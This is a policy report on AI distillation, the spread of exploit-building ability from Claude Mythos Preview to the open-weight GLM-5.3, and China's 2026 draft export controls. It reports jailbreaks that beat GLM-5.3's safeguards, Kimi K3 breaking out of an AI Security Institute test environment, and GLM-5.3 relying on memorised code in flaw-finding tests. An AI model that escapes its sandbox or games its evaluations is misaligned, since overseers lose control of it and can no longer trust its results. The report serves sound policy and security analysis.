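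The agencies also say Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Fable's answers are unlikely to have shaped more than the last stage of K3's training. Moonshot says K3 improved because of original changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

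### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers three ways developers with so much less compute could keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and training on the leaders' outputs. A method closes the gap only if it helps the followers more than it helps the leaders.

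Chinese developers have invented methods of their own, such as DeepSeek's MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. But leaders can adopt published methods too, and they can afford more experiments and higher salaries. The Epoch article therefore predicts that innovation will favour the leaders if it favours anyone.

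Developers can copy a competitor's advance quickly. Several produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. A follower still has to find out which methods work and complete a training run. MiniMax and Z.ai spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy the answers to their research questions.

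Distillation favours followers more clearly, because a leader has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI has only patchy evidence of how much it helps. The open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training process. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation saves several times the compute across a broad range of skills, though probably not ten times. A fourfold saving, for example, would reduce a tenfold compute disadvantage to a factor of two and a half.

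Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, took a similar view in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She told senators that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind. A US official told Reuters that Washington thinks it is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, citing advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

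American developers also train models on the outputs of Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

The most direct evidence comes from late 2026, after American companies had tightened their defences. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because the safeguards had become more effective, according to a source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report published in The Business Times. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. These accounts come from a few anonymous people, and the new US rule on renting chips abroad was also starting to cause delays.

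Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that month. The company says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models about three or four times its size. If the claim is true, Z.ai can make progress through its own research even when the outputs of American models are harder to get.

### Defences and the cost of selling access

Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, because a student model learns more from the reasoning than from the final answer. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of some conversations and from passing a newer model's reasoning to an older one. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its measures cut the amount of reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99%. Anyone with an account can still get the final answers.

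Account checks make it harder to collect those answers in bulk. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational, start-up and security-research accounts, and it bans accounts whose requests look like distillation. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information to detect distillation campaigns. Sharing is important because a distiller needs only one good model to copy. Reuters' source said that Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use.

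All of these defences affect honest customers. A single request from a distiller can look exactly like ordinary work, so a strict filter also blocks legitimate requests. Anthropic says its system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases, but acknowledges lost revenue and disruption for some users. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

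Close monitoring also gives users less privacy. According to Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*, Anthropic secretly began checking in March for signs that users were linked to China and withdrew the check after a researcher discovered it.

Developers sell the same outputs that distillers train on, so wide access weakens a government's control even while the weights stay secret. A developer could keep its best model for itself or a few trusted partners, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, but it would then give up most of the sales that pay for training the next one.

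### Legislation and sanctions

Distillation itself is not illegal. It can break a developer's terms of service, but a Chinese company may have little reason to fear a lawsuit in the United States. LawAI argues that "model theft" is the wrong description, since a distiller never obtains the weights or source code, and that copyright doesn't protect the outputs it does obtain.

Congress is considering sanctions instead. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract capabilities from American models and to consider adding them to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Bloomberg reported on a draft of the bill in April, and in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions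 were "on the table", but by mid-October the government had not blacklisted anyone over distillation.

Sanctions would punish a company after it had the answers, and they would require convincing proof of who collected them. Beijing has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the accusations to hold back China's AI industry. Toner also warns that focusing on distillation could distract from the theft of model weights, which would give a thief the whole model.

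### If distillation stopped

Ending distillation would probably lengthen the open-weight lag but not make it permanent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation would first slow the post-training of intermediate releases, while limits on computing power would do more to slow the pretraining of new flagship models.

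A rough calculation suggests how long the extra delay might be. Suppose distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor s. Without it, the follower has to wait until cheaper training and a larger computing budget make up the difference:

extra delay in years = log(s) / log(g × b)

Here g is again the factor by which the required compute falls each year, and b is the factor by which the follower's own compute grows each year. If s is 4, g is 3 and b is 5, the delay is about six months. If the follower's compute doesn't grow, the delay is about 15 months. CAISI recently judged leading Chinese open models to be six to eight months behind, so these delays might double or triple their lag.

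The delay could be longer for narrow skills, because distillation sometimes saves far more than fourfold on them. It would be shorter if followers found other sources of training data, some of which no access control can restrict. For example, the US agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

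## From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3: how long a restricted capability stayed restricted

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at attacking software that the company gave it only to selected defenders. About 20 weeks later, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building working attacks in some of Anthropic's tests. Defenders found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview's help, but the security benefit depends on how many fixes reached users.

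### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Mythos Preview was the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use. Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software, instead of selling it to everyone (Anthropic, 2026). The programme's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

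By launch day, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview only to gain time, because it expected other developers to reach the same ability. Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments and companies to concentrate on using it well.

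The restriction loosened in June with the public release of Fable 5, though Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved users.

### Whether Mythos Preview was overrated

The restriction on Mythos Preview protected nobody if the model had no unusual ability. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often more cheaply. The security company Aisle claimed its AI agents did better than Mythos in several tests.

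In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, another tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), did call the model a step up over its predecessors. The improvement was largest in simulated attacks with many steps. One is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, finished it in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. This version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulations.

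Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was two or three months ahead.

The sceptics and the testers were mostly looking at different skills. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it. Aisle's claim and the comparison with human researchers both concern the first step, or at least don't address the second. Finding flaws was never very restricted. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep tested GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3, in June and found it about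 level with American models at that task. The ability to build exploits was much scarcer, so its spread is the one worth timing.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

Anthropic compared the two models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by at least this much about half the time, so the test can't show which model is better.

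A 12% success rate offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. Ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 72% of the time. In practice, the successes probably cluster on the easier flaws, so more attempts would help a lot with some flaws and not at all with others.

Anthropic's second test used 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal benchmark and counted how often a model took full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. With so few successes, the difference between them means little. It is more informative that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 and two other prominent open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had all scored zero.

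GLM-5.3 also found several previously unreported flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit. This took about a day and less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

As released, GLM-5.3 refused direct malicious requests, but simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Other developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

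Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test models like this one, so it has reasons to emphasise the danger. But its results broadly agree with those of the US evaluator CAISI, which on 17 September called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

Z.ai's own figures are more mixed. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored higher than the newer Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. The ExploitBench scores are much higher than the success rates Anthropic reported, probably because they give credit for partial progress towards an exploit. Z.ai's figures suggest that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Anthropic's April model but not with its June one.

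### Longer attacks and remembered code

A real intrusion usually takes more than one exploit. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model has to plan an attack, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). GLM-5.2 had completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

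The best closed models do much better. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in another Irregular assessment, though the tests were not identical. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* adds that closed models completed all twelve scenarios in a further assessment. According to Irregular, GLM-5.3 is following a progression that began among closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. This could put GLM-5.3 up to eight months behind on long attacks, although Irregular did not say that it equals GPT-5.2.

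Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had deliberately added to open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized from training. A model that has memorized the original program can compare it with the altered version, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this because the code is already in the model's weights.

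Scores on tests like this one therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 would find flaws in software it has never seen. They don't necessarily overstate how close it is to the leading models, since Irregular has seen closed models do the same thing. The new browser flaws in Anthropic's tests are better evidence of ability, because a model would not have found them so easily by recalling an earlier version of the program.

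### How long the restriction lasted

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, which puts their release at about 28 August. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access under controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
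| Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected defenders | 7 April | 0 |
| Fable 5 goes on public sale with safeguards | 9 June | 63 |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 129 |
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | about 28 August | 143 |
| CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 | 17 September | 163 |
| Anthropic publishes its evaluation | 29 September | 175 |

The 143-day interval (about 4.7 months) applies only to exploit building as Anthropic measured it. The advantage of restricted access lasted longer for long attacks, where GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best closed models. An attacker could also have obtained a similar ability earlier by stealing weights or getting past the safeguards on a closed model.

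The buffer had been over for nearly three weeks when an official assessment confirmed it. Z.ai published its own benchmark scores two weeks before it released the weights, but defenders had to decide whether to believe a company advertising its product. An independent evaluation during those two weeks would have given them a more reliable warning.

eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks. Within about ten weeks, the GLM series went from no successes to a few on both Anthropic's hardest test and Irregular's long scenarios. A regulator watching for a new large pretraining run would not have anticipated this improvement.

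It is also risky to treat 143 days as a natural rate of spread, because the figure depended on what Z.ai chose to train for. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had not reached the same level in Anthropic's tests, so the restriction would have lasted longer if Z.ai had concentrated on another skill or had not released the weights.

### Measuring the open-weight lag

Evaluators usually measure the lag by giving an open-weight model the same tests as older closed models. They look for the earliest closed model that did at least as well, and then subtract the dates:

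lag = release date of open model − release date of earliest closed model with an equal score

AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On AISI's other cyber tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

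| Open-weight model | Evaluator | What the evaluator compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability, against GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber ability, against Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber ability, two kinds of test | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, reported by Kumari | Combined cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |

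Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the evaluators tested. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged by six months in overall ability and four months in cyber ability. A single figure can therefore mislead a government concerned about a specific danger. Open-weight models may spread some skills much sooner than their overall scores suggest, especially skills that a developer can train using automatic tests, as Z.ai did.

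The lag is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows until the next one. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind Opus 4.6 in June. Without a better open-weight model, that gap would have grown to more than six months by late August. But Kimi K3 came out in July and, according to CAISI, was better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits, scoring 32% on ExploitBench. Evaluators tend to test new models just after release, so the published lags are probably shorter than the average over time.

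The estimated lag also depends on when a closed model counts as released. CAISI's comparison for GLM-5.3 included American systems that only vetted users could use. For an attacker without that access, GLM-5.3 may not have been behind. The closed models open to the public had safeguards that worked in Anthropic's tests, while people could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards. On the other hand, companies use their models internally before announcing them, so counting from the announcement makes the lag look shorter than it is.

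The steady decline in AISI's range suggests that open-weight developers are closing the gap in cyber ability. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, an open-weight model that stayed four months behind that trend would have taken about eleven months to match it. GLM-5.3 came close on two exploit tests in less than five. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI's interval is wide and its index covers more than those two tests. It still gives some reason to doubt that an unusually large jump at the frontier gives defenders an unusually long time to prepare.

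### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That is an average of at least 57 a day over the 175 days from the programme's launch to their post. Someone has to check each report, write a fix and make sure the fix breaks nothing else. Many important programs depend on small teams or volunteers, for whom fixing vulnerabilities is probably a bigger bottleneck than finding them.

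A fix protects people only once they install it. In a simple model,

share of flaws removed from an average machine = share fixed × share of fixes installed

Suppose maintainers fixed 80% of the flaws and users installed half the fixes. The average machine would still have 60% of the flaws. Phones and browsers often update themselves within days, but hospital equipment, factory controllers and old routers can go years without an update. The 10,000 figure counts discoveries, so it is a poor measure of how many machines became safer before GLM-5.3 arrived.

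Installing fixes has become more urgent, because a capable model can quickly turn a published flaw into an attack. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two known flaws to build a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a researcher's time, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Organisations that used to wait several weeks before installing updates may no longer have that long. Each fix from Glasswing also risked drawing attackers' attention to the flaw it repaired.

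The buffer also helped some defenders more than others. Glasswing's launch partners could examine their own products and widely used open-source code. A small company that made specialised software had no access in April, so it gained little time unless its product relied on software the partners had repaired. Anthropic has since reorganised the programme into three access tiers, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. It lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 among the available models. Wider access helps more defenders, but it also creates more accounts that an attacker might steal or misuse.

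Attackers don't yet seem to have caused a disaster with these abilities. The AI commentator thezvi wrote in *AI #192* that most of the important hacks so far that autumn came from security testers and caused no major damage. This may be because the buffer helped, because attackers need a few months to adopt a new tool, or because victims had not yet noticed. Running the full GLM-5.3 takes a lot of computing power, as Tom's Hardware notes, which may slow some attackers. The $20.40 test suggests that the cost would not stop many who could use the smaller model or pay someone else to host it.

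### Whether publishing the weights helped defenders

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted models like Mythos. The company argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, Baptista and Chen report. Z.ai's researchers used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities, 1,097 of them of medium or higher severity, in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the vulnerabilities were about 40 years old. These are the company's figures, and they too count flaws found rather than fixed.

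Open-weight models have practical advantages for defenders, who can run them on their own computers without sending confidential code or records of an attack to another company. Defenders also can't lose access the way Fable 5's customers did in June, when Anthropic had to cut them off. Axios reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach. Because examining an attack can look much like planning one, a closed model's filters might have blocked some of that work.

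The case against publication rests mainly on timing. Attackers got GLM-5.3's weights on the same day as the small teams Z.ai wanted to help. An attacker needs only one flaw, and can use it until defenders have found it, repaired it and got the repair to every user. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the announcement on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills approach the best available. Like Anthropic, OpenAI would gain if customers came to distrust free alternatives.

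Z.ai partly accepted the point about timing when it delayed the release of the weights by two weeks. It also built in systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, though users who download the weights can run the model without them. Two weeks is enough for a few security partners to find some serious flaws, but seldom enough for a fix to reach most of the machines that need it.

Publishing the weights probably helps defenders more than attackers over time, because fixes accumulate and maintained software eventually runs out of old flaws. In the first months, attackers are more likely to gain, especially against software that nobody updates. A longer delay between giving defenders access and publishing the weights would keep most of the benefit and reduce the early harm, but Z.ai would have to accept losing users to any competitor that published sooner.

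The next buffer began in September, when OpenAI started rolling out GPT-6 Astra. If the lag in cyber ability stays at 4 to 7 months, an equally capable open-weight model would arrive between January and April 2027.

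## China's 2026 draft export controls on large AI models

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of very large models. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so the rules could affect when people abroad can download the next one. The rules cannot recall GLM-5.3 or other models whose weights are already public. The draft provides for automatic licences for open-source publication, so for now Beijing seems to want advance notice of releases more than a halt to them.

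### What the draft covers

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The 2026 draft would add 40 entries in AI, biomedicine and solar power. Of the 23 in AI, six are bans and 17 are licence requirements, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm. For example, the draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and require a licence for some technology that uses AI to find software flaws.

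A large model's core technology would also need a licence if the model meets any one of three criteria:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is "globally leading", meaning that it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

Core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code, architecture design and methods for training or running the model efficiently.

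Reports disagree about how the criteria combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) applies the size test only to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The law firm and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) treat compute, size and rank as alternatives, so meeting any one is enough. Their reading is more reliable because both worked from the draft itself. If a model had to meet all three criteria, the rule would cover no released Chinese model that ChinaTalk knew of, since none had estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP.

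Separate entries in the draft would ban the export of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category, and require a licence for those trained on "important data". The draft exempts a model if important data make up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets other conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing the important data. Developers seldom publish what they trained on, so outsiders usually can't tell which models these entries cover.

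### Which models would need a licence

| Model | 10^26 FLOP | 2 trillion parameters | Top-ten rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Below, by public estimates | Above, at 2.8 trillion | Probably |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Below, by public estimates | Above | Unclear |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below, by public estimates | Below | Unclear |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Below, by public estimates | Below | Unclear |

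Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are large enough for the licence requirement to apply to any core technology their developers have kept private. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights and technical report on 27 July, according to People's Daily's *如何炼成全球参数最大开源模型* (2026), so the rule would not cover them. It would still cover the model's unpublished checkpoints and training code.

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 could come under the rule for large models only through their rank, which nobody can yet judge. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, but names no ranking body. Even with only one list per measure, there would be 50 places. DeepSeek might qualify through its popularity on a marketplace like OpenRouter, and GLM-5.3 through a cybersecurity test.

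The ranking test is vague, but unlike a fixed threshold, it wouldn't need revising to keep covering the leading models, because new models would push old ones out of the top ten. For the same reason, it would give no lasting control over a particular dangerous capability.

The compute threshold, which matches California's, has little effect yet. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites. If they grew fivefold a year, as frontier runs have, one would first cross the threshold in about a year.

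Thresholds based on parameter count cover Chinese models sooner than those based on training compute, because many of these models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 95 billion per token. To reach 10^26 FLOP at six operations per active parameter per token, its developers would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens, roughly 160 times as many as Covenant-72B's participants used.

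However, developers choose how many parameters a model has, and ChinaTalk warns that they could stay just under the limit. If Z.ai is right that GLM-5.4 matches much larger models, they might lose little by doing so. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 would be over the limit, with roughly 3 trillion parameters according to The Business Times.

### What counts as an export

The commerce ministry told journalists that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (answers reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026).

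| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or programming interface (API) | No export licence |
| As a lightweight version on a user's own device | No export licence |
| As weights that are already public | No export licence |
| As newly published open weights | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
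| As private weights given to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

Oddly, a developer could therefore get an automatic licence to publish weights worldwide but would need an ordinary one to share them privately with a single foreign company. The burden would fall most heavily on businesses that want to license closed models to foreign cloud providers or customers.

It is uncertain how automatic the licences would be. The ministry says companies could export as soon as they file. But *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites the analyst Alex Colville, who thinks it is unclear what this means in practice. Colville also warns that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers.

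### Control before and after publication

Beijing can order a Chinese developer to delay a release but has no authority over most copies already downloaded. If it stopped new releases, users abroad would still have Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 but would fall further behind each month unless another developer published a better model. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to publish before the rule becomes final.

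One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it. The requirement also covers exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue. It connects the provision on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta, a deal that Chinese regulators later had reversed.

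On 22 October, a state-media account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The account didn't name the models. Registration has not been much of an obstacle so far, since it took the two companies six days at most. In Farrell and Newman's terms, Beijing has gained a panopticon effect without yet using the chokepoint effect.

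Public consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, Bloomberg's reporters still described the controls as a proposal.

### Openness and the fear of losing control

Chinese leaders want to encourage open-source AI and to limit the risks of AI's rapid advance, two aims that are hard to combine. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and warned about AI's rapid advance in the same speech (The Wire China, 2026). Open models have won Chinese companies users and trust abroad, though at some cost in revenue.

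The draft controls also give Beijing something to offer other governments. The commerce ministry promises easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. Countries that depend on Chinese models would have a practical reason to join.

The ministry says it fears that criminals or other non-state groups will use Chinese AI to attack infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) gives some grounds for this fear. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

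Since the draft appeared, Tencent has released its Hy4 model with reduced cyber functions, and Moonshot has done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. How much this helps depends on the method. If the companies kept cyber skills out of training, an attacker would have to train the model further to add them. If they only trained the model to refuse, users could remove the refusals, as they did with GLM-5.3. The draft is probably not the only reason for this caution, since Z.ai had already run security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August.

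### Restriction, bargaining tool or signal

The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, called it "more than routine maintenance". The draft looks most like a real restriction on the cyber technologies it would ban and on private transfers of weights. It looks less like one on open releases, which would get the easiest kind of licence.

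Beijing has used the catalogue to bargain before. In 2020, it added algorithms to the list after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. More recent additions have covered rare earths, magnets and battery materials, which other countries struggle to buy elsewhere. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times, also presents the draft alongside complaints about American investment limits and forced technology transfer.

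Open-weight models are a weaker bargaining tool than rare earths because users can keep what they have already downloaded. American companies also have strong closed models at home. A cut-off would do more harm to start-ups and research institutions that cannot afford those models, but these groups have little influence over Washington. The timing doesn't suggest a confrontation either, as KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* notes that the two governments were then making progress on AI safety talks and a channel for reporting incidents.

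Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a signal that Beijing can shut off the supply of models, though it isn't doing so now. This interpretation best fits the automatic licences and quick registrations. The signal is credible because, once licensing is in place, officials could slow a release by taking longer to approve it.

### Commercial pressure and American policy

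Companies may stop releasing their models' weights before any government requires it. Anyone can host an open-weight model and compete with its developer, so releasing the weights gives away a larger investment as training costs rise. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and it unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen without the weights. Ding and Anderson link that decision to worries about cyberattacks, but Alibaba would have had a commercial reason to withhold the weights anyway. The draft adds another reason, because a company would not need an export licence to sell access to a model running in China.

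American policy mostly favours open weights. The government's AI Action Plan endorses them as a source of innovation. In March, Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral AI, Thinking Machines Lab and others to build open frontier models, and in July it started an alliance with Microsoft, IBM and others to develop open security tools. Nvidia benefits because people need chips to run open models.

The US government also tests Chinese open models through CAISI and compares them with American ones. Defenders can learn from these tests what a model can do, though for GLM-5.3 they could do so only after the model was published. The tests give the government no power over a model's release.

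### Prospects for joint rules

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open-weight models are a good subject for cooperation between the United States and China. Researchers anywhere can inspect published weights, so neither government has to trust the other's account of them. Both governments value open models, and a disaster involving one model could turn the public against all open models. Loke and Casper propose a technical working group that could develop shared standards for high-risk models and, later, limits on certain capabilities.

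An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the models that matter, since American and Chinese organisations make nearly all the models near the frontier. But inspecting weights after publication is too late to prevent harm. A useful agreement would require tests before publication, when only the developer and perhaps its own government have access to the weights.

Later inspection could still discourage governments from misreporting those tests. If each government tested its own developers' models with an agreed method and shared the results before release, the other could repeat the tests on the published weights and discover a false report within days or weeks. The method would have to measure what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, because testing refusals would reveal little about how attackers could use the model.

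Mistrust is the main obstacle to a US-Chinese agreement on open models. Chinese officials value these models partly because they reduce the effect of US chip controls, while American officials worry that China's lead in open models weakens those controls. Either side could use a safety standard to hold back the other's companies. The US also has no licensing system for publishing model weights, and its testing scheme is voluntary. Shared test methods and warnings about dangerous models therefore look achievable sooner than a joint limit on what developers may publish.

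### Whether a lost chokepoint can return

The draft shows that a government can regain control over new model releases as long as the developers are within its jurisdiction, even though open publication seemed to put Chinese models beyond any government's control. For example, if Beijing required a licence for open releases and an ordinary licence took three months, the requirement could add three months to the 4 to 7 months by which open models trail in cyber ability.

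That extra time would last only if nobody else published a comparable model first. An American coalition, a European company or a thief who stole the weights could do so. Defenders everywhere would benefit from a delay, but only Beijing could decide whether to impose one and for how long.

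## How quickly each control is weakening, and whether that is a reason to act now

Controls over a single AI capability last months. Controls that depend on how much compute training takes last a few years, and controls over chipmaking could last a decade or more. The case for acting early is strong where waiting does irreversible damage, as when dealers sell chips without recording the buyer. It is weaker for detailed rules, which a government can often write later with better information.

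### The cases compared

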